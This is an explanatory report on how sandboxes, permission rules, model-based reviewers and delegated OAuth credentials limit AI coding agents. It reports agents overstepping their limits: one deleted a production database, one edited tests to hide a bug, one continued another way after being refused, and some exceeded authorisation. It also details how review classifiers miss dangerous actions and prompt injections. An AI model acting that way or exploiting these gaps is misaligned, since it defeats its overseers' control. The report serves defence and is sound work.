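Wiesen's first version needed no administrator rights. It successfully used Windows file permissions to limit where commands could write. To limit network access, it changed settings so that common tools sent their traffic to a dead address. A program that ignored those settings could still connect, so Wiesen called the restriction "only advisory". The Windows firewall could have blocked connections more reliably, but the commands ran under the developer's own account, and the firewall could not distinguish them from the developer's other programs.

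The current version of Codex's sandbox creates two extra user accounts on the machine and runs each of the agent's commands under one of them. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the first account, and Codex uses the second for commands that are allowed network access. Creating the accounts and the firewall rule requires administrator rights once, during setup.

OpenAI has kept a version of the sandbox that needs no administrator rights, for companies whose policies prevent this setup. OpenAI describes this version as weaker and recommends it only as a fallback. A company that restricts administrator rights to protect its laptops may therefore leave its agents with the weaker sandbox unless its IT department does the setup.

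The documentation on file reads is less clear. In June 2026, OpenAI stated that on native Windows, a managed rule against reading certain files covered Codex's file tools but not terminal commands. According to the July documentation on permission profiles, the stronger sandbox can enforce file boundaries, and Codex refuses policies that the weaker one cannot enforce. The difference may reflect the change to profiles. A company can check its set-up by denying access to a harmless test file and asking the agent to run a script that opens it.

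### Which layer covers which action

The table compares the two layers in Claude Code, with the sandbox on.

| Action | Permission rule | Local sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's file tool reads a customer record | Can block the read | Does not apply, because the tool runs outside it |
| A test script reads the same record | Checks only the command that starts the script | Can block the read if the file is on its denied list |
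| A terminal command sends a request to a website | Checks only the text of the command | Can block the request by hostname |
| A connector changes a record in a remote service | Can block the tool or require approval, but cannot judge the change | Cannot judge the change |

An administrator can block both kinds of file read with one permission rule. Claude Code adds the paths from its file rules to the sandbox configuration, so a rule that denies reading the customer folder also applies to scripts when the sandbox is on. The agent's file tool can still read a path that appears only on the sandbox's own denied list, so it is safer to write the restriction as a permission rule and turn the sandbox on.

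The same asymmetry affects network access. Allowing the web tool to fetch from a domain also lets sandboxed commands connect there, unless a managed lock prevents it. But the sandbox's domain list does not limit the web tool. An administrator who wants the agent to read a documentation site may therefore also let its commands send data there.

The sandbox cannot directly control changes in a remote service, because they happen on another company's machines. Suppose Dana's agent can connect to the provider that hosts the invoice database. A request to check the database's status and a request to delete it may go to the same hostname over the same encrypted connection, in which case the sandbox must allow both or block both. A sandbox that allowed connections to the hosting service would not have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting a production database.

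A rule on the connector is only slightly more precise. In a Claude Code settings file, it can cover one tool, such as the one that updates a ticket, but not particular tickets or values. Codex has a comparable limit, since OpenAI states that permission profiles apply to local commands and that connectors have their own controls. Codex requires approval for any connector tool labelled as destructive, but this works only if the tool's developer labelled it correctly.

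### OpenAI's settings for its own staff

In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it combines these layers in its internal Codex settings. Staff can choose the read-only or workspace-write sandbox, but the managed policy rules out full access. The agent can write to the usual development folders without approval. A second model reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox and can approve those it classifies as low-risk.

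The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's example permits its own domains and a Microsoft login page, and blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can publish text. Web searches use only the cache. Staff must log in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, and Codex keeps their credentials in the operating system's protected store.

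For routine work, the published command rules let the agent view pull requests and inspect Kubernetes, a system that runs a company's services across many machines, without approval and outside the sandbox. These commands only read information, so they are unlikely to break anything, but the Kubernetes rule does not limit which resources the agent can read. If a developer's account can read passwords stored there, the agent can read them too, and the passwords can then reach the model. Another company would need to limit what its developers' accounts can read in Kubernetes before copying the rule.

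OpenAI also logs the agent's activity. The logs can include the user's prompts, approval decisions, the results of actions and each connection that the network policy allowed or blocked. When security software on a laptop reports unusual activity, another AI system compares the alert with these logs and sends its analysis to the security team. This helps the team distinguish an attack from a mistake, but only after the agent has acted. OpenAI also adjusts the policy based on how often the sandbox blocks a connection or triggers an approval request.

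### Permission designs in eleven agent systems

Barbaste and colleagues examined agent harnesses in July 2026 and found that few have as many layers of protection as Codex. Its source code contains four: command rules, hooks, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox for each major operating system. At the other end of the range, Mini-SWE-Agent checks almost nothing by default. The study compares how the systems are built and does not measure how many harmful actions each design stops. For Claude Code, it relied on a copy of the source code that had circulated outside Anthropic.

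The study names only three systems with their own operating-system sandbox: Codex, Gemini CLI (Google's terminal agent) and, as an option, Claude Code. An earlier edition suggested that larger systems were more likely to have one, but a later, larger sample contradicted this. Building a sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, and some large projects have put that effort into other work.

Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, is one of the largest systems in the study and has no such sandbox. Users who want isolation can run its commands in a separate environment, such as a container. On the user's own machine, Hermes checks commands against 47 patterns for dangerous commands. It also blocks commands that match any of 12 patterns for the most destructive actions, such as erasing a disk, even when the user has turned approvals off. Hermes reads the approval setting only once, at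 startup, so that planted instructions cannot change it later. Both pattern checks still depend on the text of the command.

OpenHands, an open-source platform, asks the model to rate the risk of each action it proposes and can combine that rating with fixed checks and an outside service. It uses the highest rating and treats the action as high-risk if one of the combined checks fails to work. Mistral's agent, Vibe, relies on patterns and user approval. It asks before writing to certain sensitive files, even in a profile that approves other actions automatically.

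OpenCode, another large open-source agent without a sandbox, allows most actions inside the project by default. It parses each command so that a permanent approval covers only a limited family of commands, such as those that commit code, rather than everything the program can do. When several rules match, the last one applies. If a company lists a rule that denies all cloud commands and then one that allows listing storage, OpenCode permits the listing, whereas Claude Code blocks it under the same two rules.

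## Approval of actions by a person or by a second model

An administrator writes an ask rule to require approval for a command, and the developer decides whether to allow the command when the agent tries to run it. If the managed policy contains an ask rule for `git push`, Claude Code asks Dana, not the administrator, for approval during work on the invoice bug. For many other actions, Claude Code and Codex can let a second model decide instead of the developer.

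### One-time and saved approvals

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the prompt for a terminal command shows the command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". As of November 2026, Anthropic lists up to four answers: approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, approve it and switch the session to auto mode, or refuse it. If the user refuses with a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues with the task. A refusal without a comment normally ends the agent's turn.

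In Claude Code, a one-time yes covers a single action. The user can instead save an allow rule, which can cover more than the command shown. For `npm test`, Claude Code offers to save `npm test *`, which covers the test command with any arguments. A standing approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

In auto mode, one approval can apply much more widely, to reads from any folder outside the project. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code now asks the first time the agent's file tools try to read outside the project folder. If Dana chooses to keep allowing such reads, Claude Code records the answer and stops asking.

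### How saved approvals change the policy

Suppose Dana saves an approval for a database command while fixing the invoice bug. Months later, with no change to the administrator's policy, an agent working on a different task in the same repository can run that command without asking for approval, even if a planted instruction led it to do so.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the terminal program had written an allow rule for terminal commands by June. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which run any code they receive. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Administrators can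 disable this mode in the managed policy.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff always allowed every command beginning with "python". In Codex, such a rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

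An administrator can limit this drift. Ask rules override allow rules, so a managed ask rule still triggers a prompt after Dana has saved an approval for the same command. A stricter option, the managed lock on users' own rules, makes saved approvals ineffective but leads to more prompts. Claude Code also has a screen that lists every rule and its source file, so developers can find and delete old approvals.

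### How carefully people answer prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since volunteers were describing their own behaviour. Most respondents (77%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

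Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests may deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on unfamiliar code with nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own production systems might do better. The experiment also did not measure how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked.

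Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

### Automatic review in Claude Code

Anthropic calls the second model in auto mode the classifier. Claude Code handles each action in this order:

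```
a permission rule matches:                      the rule decides, with some exceptions
otherwise, a read or an edit in the project:    usually runs
otherwise:                                      the classifier decides
```

Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks Dana to approve a push if an ask rule covers pushes. It also asks before using a connector tool that the company has set to need approval, in sessions where that setting reaches Claude Code. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, so a saved rule for all Python commands doesn't let a command skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force.

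The classifier receives Dana's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's earlier actions. When Claude Code itself sends the request for review, it leaves out the results of those actions so that instructions planted in a file cannot reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans what the agent reads and, according to Anthropic, adds a warning to the agent's context if the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

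By default, the classifier blocks actions that deploy to production, send sensitive data to outside services, or irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. It allows pushes to most branches of the current repository, including the main one, although GitHub's branch protections still apply. Ordinary file edits in the project skip the classifier, so if Dana's agent edits the test file to delete the test that exposes the invoice bug, no second model reviews the edit first.

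If Dana types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until Dana lifts the restriction. But this instruction exists only in the conversation, so Claude Code may drop it when condensing a long session, which can't happen to a deny rule.

When the classifier blocks an action, the model receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting Dana. An automated run usually has nobody to prompt, so the action does not run and the agent continues without it.

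A company can turn auto mode off in its managed policy, and sessions already in auto mode switch out of it when they receive the setting. The company can also make auto mode the starting mode, but developers can switch to another mode during a session. In August, Enterprise customers had to opt in to auto mode, but it is now the default on every plan, so a company that has never chosen a setting probably has it on.

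### Automatic review in Codex

Codex has a comparable feature, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* called "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" in May 2026. The sandbox does not change. When an action would normally need the user's approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox, Codex sends the request to a second model instead. Actions that the sandbox already permits are not reviewed, and requests to operate a desktop application still go to the user.

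The reviewing model receives the agent's earlier actions and their results, and it can run its own read-only checks. It therefore has more evidence than Claude Code's classifier, but it also reads text where an attacker could have planted instructions.

According to OpenAI, the reviewer rates each request by risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need clear enough authorisation from the user, and critical-risk actions never run. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route, which addresses the problem that Salerno and colleagues' interviewee described. Dana can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again.

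An administrator can restrict which reviewers Codex may use, and so require review by a person or by the model. The company can also replace part of the reviewer's written policy with its own.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reduction in interruptions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

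### What reviewing models miss

Measured error rates vary widely with the test. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far in pursuit of its task, and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead it. Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in real use.

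Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on a harder benchmark of their own, AmPermBench, which contains 128 requests for work on running systems. Each request makes the user's aim clear but doesn't specify exactly what the agent should change, how far it may go or how risky the work is. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation.

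More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never received. Among the 160 actions it evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The 81% and 17% figures are compatible because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, which are less common in ordinary work. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, so the current miss rate may be lower, but it still doesn't check ordinary edits inside the project.

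A reviewer that judges only the text of a request can approve a harmful action, even when the request is clear. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command starts a program that destroys files. In a similar case, the user asks for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deletes three tables. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The rate fell to 6.9% when the researchers replaced the classifier with Caper, which first runs the command in a container without network access. Caper then gives the reviewing model a report of what changed and undoes the changes if the model rejects them.

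Both arrangements used the same OpenAI model as reviewer, so the improvement came from better evidence. The method works only for effects that Caper can contain and reverse. If a command tries to delete a remote database, the container blocks the connection, so the report shows the attempt but not the effect it would have had. If network access were on, the deletion would happen before the reviewer decided, and Caper could not undo it.

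Reviewing models also work better with clearer written policies. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 specialised reviewing models and two general ones on invented agent actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised detection in all 23 models available for the comparison. In one model, the detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of harmless actions. Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor in this field. In Claude Code, an administrator can similarly describe the company's trusted services to the classifier, which Anthropic says otherwise trusts only the project folder and the repository's configured remotes.

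### Rules that people write in advance

People who respond badly to approval prompts might make better decisions before the work starts. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were required for the day's goals. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond those goals.

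Participants in the first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and left the rest for the participant to decide. Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
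|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model review first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Its adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that approved every action and 14.5 points lower than in the model-review group. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

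Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. Yan's data do not show why the group with rules approved more.

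The participants were not developers, nothing real was at stake, and the categories were so broad that "ask" may often have been the sensible choice. The study also provides little evidence about errors by reviewing models, because the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participant. The narrower lesson for an administrator is that "ask" blocks an action only if the person who answers refuses, even though it looks like a cautious midpoint between "allow" and "deny".

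### Research prototypes and commercial agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, July 2026) surveys 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner started from influential papers, followed the citations to 30 candidates, and dropped nine that did not fit, for example because every user would get the same policy. Of the 21, twelve were preprints, eight had passed peer review, and one was an open-source system without a paper.

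Michael and Roesner identify four themes:

- **Low effort for the user**, for example through rules in ordinary language (12 systems).
- **Formal specifications**, which state a policy precisely enough for mathematical analysis (11 systems).
- **Deterministic enforcement**, in which fixed program code or the user, not a language model, decides whether an action complies (12 systems).
- **Continuous control**, meaning that users can change or revoke a permission later (6 systems).

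None of the 21 fully achieves all of the first three. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These products mostly either prompted the user often or relied on a model whose decisions the user could barely inspect or control. Under the "Needs approval" setting, Claude created an email draft without asking, although Anthropic says this setting requires confirmation for every call. A company that relies on the setting should therefore test it with a harmless tool.

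Commercial products generally did better than the prototypes on revocation, but Cowork users could not withdraw an agent's access to a folder, and an old session still had that access when they reopened it. The survey overstates the contrast in enforcement for managed coding agents. Claude Code, which was not among the five, and Codex both combine approvals with deny rules and sandboxes that are enforced without a model.

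### Which decisions to leave to a person

The case for model review is strongest where approval prompts are frequent, because people become less attentive as prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The review method may not explain the whole gap, because developers may choose different modes for different work.

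A model's mistakes are harder to notice than a person's. Claude Code lists the actions its classifier recently blocked, but an action it wrongly approved runs just like the hundreds it approved correctly. The explanation for a block is often only the name of a rule. A weakness in the classifier is also likely to affect every developer who uses it, whereas individual developers make different mistakes. A log of actions would at least let people find such errors afterwards, and 58% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted one.

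A company can therefore let the model handle routine requests, deny what no developer should approve, and keep ask rules for rare actions with serious consequences. Even those prompts are weak protection, since Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands early in a session. A required GitHub review by a second developer is safer for changes to production code, because the reviewer is not in the middle of the task and can see the whole change.

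## Whose authority the agent uses in other company systems

Suppose Dana's agent has fixed the invoice bug and proposes marking the ticket as resolved in Jira. Dana approves, and the laptop sends Jira the request and a credential, but no record of the approval. Jira uses the credential to determine whether to update the ticket and whose name to log.

The company can let the agent use an employee's login, give the agent its own account, or issue a credential that identifies both the employee and the agent. This choice affects what the agent can reach, what an investigator can learn from the log, and what the company has to revoke to stop the agent.

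### Borrowed logins and separate accounts

An agent acts as an employee when it runs a command-line tool that the employee has signed in to, or uses a token that the employee created. Security engineers call this impersonation, because the service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. The agent can do everything the credential allows, and the service logs its actions under the employee's name. If they share one credential, revoking it stops them both.

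An agent with its own account, usually a service account, has the same permissions no matter who gives it a task. If that account can deploy the invoice service and Dana can't, Dana may be able to deploy it by asking the agent. The log shows the agent's name but not Dana's. The company can disable the account without affecting anyone's login, but this stops the agent for everybody. If Dana leaves the company, the account keeps working.

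A credential that names both Dana and the agent is called delegation. It lets a service check the permissions of each before it acts.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the service's log shows | What revocation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Whatever Dana's credential allows | Dana | Stops the agent, and Dana too if they share the credential |
| Own account | Whatever the account allows, whoever asks | The agent | Stops the agent for everyone; Dana's departure has no effect |
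| Credential naming both | What both may do, if the service checks both | Dana and the agent | Can remove either one's access separately, though issued tokens may last until they expire |

Many companies do not give their agents separate identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 standards, regulations and papers, cites a figure of 21.9% for organisations that do. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which can be worse than using a person's login because the log may not show which person or agent acted.

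In 2026, BlueFlag Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, reported that 56% of organisations have autonomous agents with their own identity, according to Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities*. This is compatible with the lower figure if one such agent is enough for an organisation to be counted. BlueFlag also found that 83% run coding agents that nobody formally approved. Where agents work under a developer's identity, most of those identities hold administrator permissions and nobody monitors them.

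These figures come from a product announcement that gives no sample size or method, and BlueFlag's product addresses the problems they describe. They are more useful as a list of things to check than as estimates. A company can find out which developer accounts its agents use and how many of those have administrator rights.

### Why delegation should replace impersonation

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, argues for delegation mainly on grounds of accountability. Suppose the log shows only that Dana exported customer records. Dana may have done it, the agent may have misread its task, or a planted instruction may have misled the agent. If the log also names the agent, the investigator knows to check the agent's session.

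Delegation also lets a company control Dana's access and the agent's separately. It can allow Dana to export customer records by hand and forbid the agent to do so, which is impossible if the service receives the same credential from both. If the agent causes problems, the company can revoke its access without revoking Dana's.

Some products label an agent's work without changing the credential it uses. Claude Code, for example, labels its pull request replies so that colleagues can see the label, but GitHub can't base permissions on it.

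Delegation does not suit every agent. South notes that an agent that clicks through a website looks like the user, so the service has no separate agent identity to check. An agent in a team's chat channel may act for several people with different permissions, and no widely used protocol supports that. WorkOS, which relays directory changes to Claude, supported South's work on the paper and has a commercial interest in identity management, but the accountability argument does not depend on any vendor's product.

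### The overlap of two sets of permissions

Under delegation, the agent should be able to do only what both Dana and the agent are allowed to do:

```
effective permissions = permissions(Dana) ∩ permissions(agent)
```

Suppose the company has four permissions in the systems that surround the invoice code:

| Permission | Dana | Agent | Agent acting for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
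| Update tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Export customer records | Yes | No | No |
| Deploy the invoice service | No | Yes | No |

The agent could export customer records using Dana's login, or use its own account to deploy the invoice service for Dana, who has no right to deploy it. Delegation prevents both but still lets the agent read and update tickets.

Unlike a second role in Claude, a second name in the credential can only narrow what the agent may do.

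The service that receives the credential, or a server in front of it, has to look up both Dana's permissions and the agent's, and allow only what both sets permit. If Jira reads only Dana's name, the agent has all of Dana's permissions there, even though the token also names the agent.

### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth is the standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account at another service. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) extends it so that a program can trade one token for another. Under its definition of delegation, the agent acts as Dana's representative but keeps its own identity.

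Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe how one large company uses the exchange. Its agents reach other systems through a gateway, a central server that stands in front of the company's connectors. For Dana, the exchange would work like this:

1. Dana logs in, and the agent receives a first token that identifies Dana and is intended for the agent.
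2. The agent sends this token to the company's login server and requests one for the gateway.
3. The login server checks the first token and issues a second, adding the agent's name.
4. The agent sends the second token to the gateway with its request. The gateway checks the token and decides whether to forward the request.

Shortened, the two tokens might contain:

```
First token:   "sub": "dana"
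               "aud": "coding-agent"

Second token:  "sub": "dana"
               "aud": "connector-gateway"
               "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
```

Both tokens name Dana in the "sub" field. The second also has an "act" field, short for "actor", that identifies the agent. The login server fills in that field, so the agent can't leave its name out.

According to Kumar and colleagues, the most common misconfiguration is a wrong audience check in step 3. The login server has to confirm that the first token was meant for the agent. Administrators often set it to look for the gateway's name instead, because the second token will go to the gateway. The server then rejects valid first tokens. Turning the check off would make the exchange work but would also let another program trade in a token that Dana had given it for a different purpose.

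### Stolen tokens and chains of agents

The login server's signature proves that the server wrote the agent's name in the token, but not that the program presenting the token is that agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for naming actors, since existing standards do not define one. In a separate article, McGuinness warns that another program can replay a stolen token without the service being able to tell.

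A company can guard against token theft by tying each token to a private key that only the agent holds. Otsuka and colleagues describe a draft standard under which the agent signs each request with that key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

If Dana's agent hands part of the work to a second agent, each exchange can add another name inside the "act" field. Kumar and colleagues say this produces a complete record of the chain. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the exchange standard has no common rules for preserving or validating such a chain. The record is therefore more dependable inside one company, where a single login server writes every name, than across several.

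Each agent in a chain should also have no more permissions than the one before it. Otsuka and colleagues explain that services can't check this automatically when they use different names for permissions. If one service uses "edit" and another uses "write" for the same permission, neither can check whether the second agent has more permissions than the first.

### A company gateway in use

Before the gateway, each team at Kumar and colleagues' company chose its own authentication for the connectors it built. Some connectors had none, and others used a single API key for all callers. When an employee left, the company had to contact every team to remove that person's access.

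The gateway now handles authentication for dozens of MCP servers. It logs people in through the company's identity provider, stores the credentials for the connected systems and records each call. The servers only have to verify the gateway's tokens.

A single server often handles requests from both people and automated jobs. An employee who asks for a summary of unread mail should have access only to their own mailbox, while a nightly job that compiles the team's calendar should not be able to act as any employee. The gateway gives the job a service account and does not give it any token that carries a person's identity.

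The riskiest requests come from a person but run under a service account. The gateway first checks whether the person may use that account, attaches the account's credential only if they may, and logs both names. This check would stop Dana from deploying the invoice service through an agent's more powerful account.

The paper describes a working system but reports no measurements of speed or errors and no simulated attacks. Its best evidence comes from a security review that asked what every agent had done for every user in the previous month, which one query of the log answered. According to the paper, the organisational work was harder than the cryptography because it required persuading each team to use the gateway and the identity team to enable token exchange.

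Other companies may not want to copy the way service accounts log in to the gateway. The accounts use a stored password, which MCP's OAuth rules prohibit, according to Otsuka and colleagues. OAuth has a separate method for programs, called client credentials, which the gateway already uses with some connected systems.

### What OAuth and SAML assume

Otsuka and colleagues identify two assumptions in OAuth that agents break: that a person is present to consent, and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Dana's agent may keep working for hours after Dana goes home, and a single task may involve GitHub, Jira and a database. Companies that use OAuth unchanged often end up giving the agent the user's own token or a broad API key.

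SAML, the older login protocol, assumes a person with a browser and a session that ends. The review rates OAuth as a partial fit for agents and says that SAML fails outright. SAML can still handle the first step, establishing that Dana has logged in, and MCP's extension for companies accepts a SAML login as its starting point. But SAML is inadequate when the agent needs to carry Dana's authority to other services.

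When the user is away, an approval request can be sent to their phone while the agent waits or does other work. South recommends this for unusual or high-risk actions. Otsuka and colleagues object that this method can't keep up with the number of actions agents take. Anthropic's experiment supports their objection, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. The method is more promising for a few requests a week than for dozens a day.

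The review also identifies two problems with MCP itself. By default, an agent that has authenticated to an MCP server can use every tool on it. Tool calls also contain no reference to the consent or policy that justified them, so an investigator can't trace a call back to a decision. The team that runs the server can fix the first problem by requiring a separate permission for each tool, but it can't fix the second.

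### Company login for a coding assistant

Chinthareddy (2025), in *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services*, built a prototype with such permissions. It connected GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code to a Python MCP server and used the open-source Keycloak as the identity provider. Through the server, Copilot could search internal documentation and code and look up information about software builds. Chinthareddy ran the system first on a laptop and later on Amazon's cloud.

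When Copilot first calls a tool, the server rejects the request and sends the editor the address where it can get a token. The editor opens a browser, the developer logs in, and Keycloak issues a token that lists the developer's permissions. In the example policy, developers can search documentation and code, while contractors can search only documentation. The server checks the token on each call.

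Checking a token took about 5 milliseconds, or 25 to 35 when the server first had to fetch Keycloak's public keys. A complete tool call took 90 to 120 milliseconds, so the usual check took roughly a twentieth of that time. Developers normally logged in once per session. The most common difficulty was registering the editor with the identity provider, and administrators often forgot to approve the local address the browser returns to after login.

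The study shows that company login adds little delay, but it did not test whether the permissions stop misuse. Chinthareddy does not report the number of users or test runs. The log records the developer's identity and the tool, but no separate identity for the agent. The agent still uses the developer's login, although with much narrower access than the developer's full account.

### MCP's enterprise-managed authorisation

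Under MCP's ordinary rules, each employee connects each service separately and approves access on a consent screen. An employee can connect a personal account by mistake, and the security team has no central record of these connections. The enterprise-managed authorisation extension moves the access decision to the company's identity provider. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) describes the aim as replacing the separate consent prompts with a single login.

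Suppose Dana's company uses Okta and has set up the extension for Jira, which Atlassian makes. Dana logs in to Claude through Okta. When the agent needs Jira, Claude requests a statement about Dana, signed by Okta and addressed to Atlassian. Okta checks Dana's groups and the company's policy before issuing it. Claude then sends the statement to Atlassian. Atlassian says it applies its own policy and then issues its own token. The agent uses that token to call Jira.

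The statement identifies Dana and the registered client, Claude, but not the particular agent session. Atlassian then issues the same kind of token as it would after an ordinary consent screen, so Atlassian determines what appears in the log.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) published the latest version of the signed statement's format in May, in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, and it was still a draft. The extension also works only if the identity provider, the agent program and the connected service all support it. In July, the OpenID Foundation (2026) proposed a public test of whether different vendors' versions work together.

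By early November, the feature was generally available on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic. Okta was the only supported identity provider. The ten listed connectors included Atlassian, Slack, Notion and Supabase, but not GitHub.

Later that month, Anthropic described a beta option in which Claude signs the statement itself, so a company does not need Okta. These statements confirm that the person is a current member of the company's Claude organisation, but they don't include any information about the person's groups. For Claude Code, they also omit how the person logged in, so a connected service can't use them to verify a second login factor.

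A company can leave individual login enabled alongside managed login. Claude tries managed login first and, if that fails, prompts the user to sign in individually. This keeps people working when the identity provider has a fault, but it may also give an employee a second way in after the company has removed their access in Okta, if they still have a working Jira login. If the company wants removing access in Okta to be final, it has to require managed login for that connector.

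### How long a connector keeps working

The Model Context Protocol documentation page *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* states that revoking access at the identity provider takes effect immediately everywhere. Anthropic's documentation is more cautious and probably more accurate. The identity provider can immediately refuse to issue new statements, but an access token that a service has already issued works until it expires or the service revokes it.

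Suppose Atlassian's tokens last an hour and Claude obtains one at 8:59. If Okta disables Dana's account at 9:00, Claude can keep using Jira until 9:59.

The delay can be longer when Claude signs the statements, because Claude keeps signing them until Dana is removed from the Claude organisation. In a company that uses Entra, that removal may not reach Claude until 9:41, or later if it has to wait in the queue. A token issued just before 9:41 would last until about 10:41. The service sets the token's lifetime, and Anthropic points out that a short one doesn't inconvenience users, since Claude renews tokens without asking them to log in. In an emergency, an administrator should also revoke Dana's tokens in the connected service.

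### Which connectors Claude's roles cover

The connector levels in Claude's roles cover only connectors that the organisation has added and that send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. These levels restrict only members whose organisation role is Custom. Members with the User role get every connector the organisation has enabled, subject to the organisation's policy for each tool.

Dana's agent might reach Jira in several ways:

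| Route to Jira | Do Claude's role settings apply? | Whose permissions Jira checks |
|---|---|---|
| Connector added by the organisation | Yes | Those of the account Dana connected |
| Connector program on Dana's laptop | No | Those of the credential the program holds |
| Command in the terminal | No | Those of the login the command uses |

An administrator who blocks Jira in Dana's role closes only the first route. The managed policy can block local connectors, and permission rules and the sandbox can restrict terminal commands. Removing Dana's access in Jira itself would close every route that depends on Dana's account, but Dana couldn't use Jira either, because Jira can't block the agent separately when it uses Dana's login.

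Even on the first route, the identity provider's policies and the connected service's permissions decide what data a connector can reach, according to Anthropic. Claude's settings do not determine which tickets the agent can read. Notion, for example, checks each person's access on every request. If Dana can open every project in Jira, a role that allows the ticket-reading tool gives the agent access to every project too.

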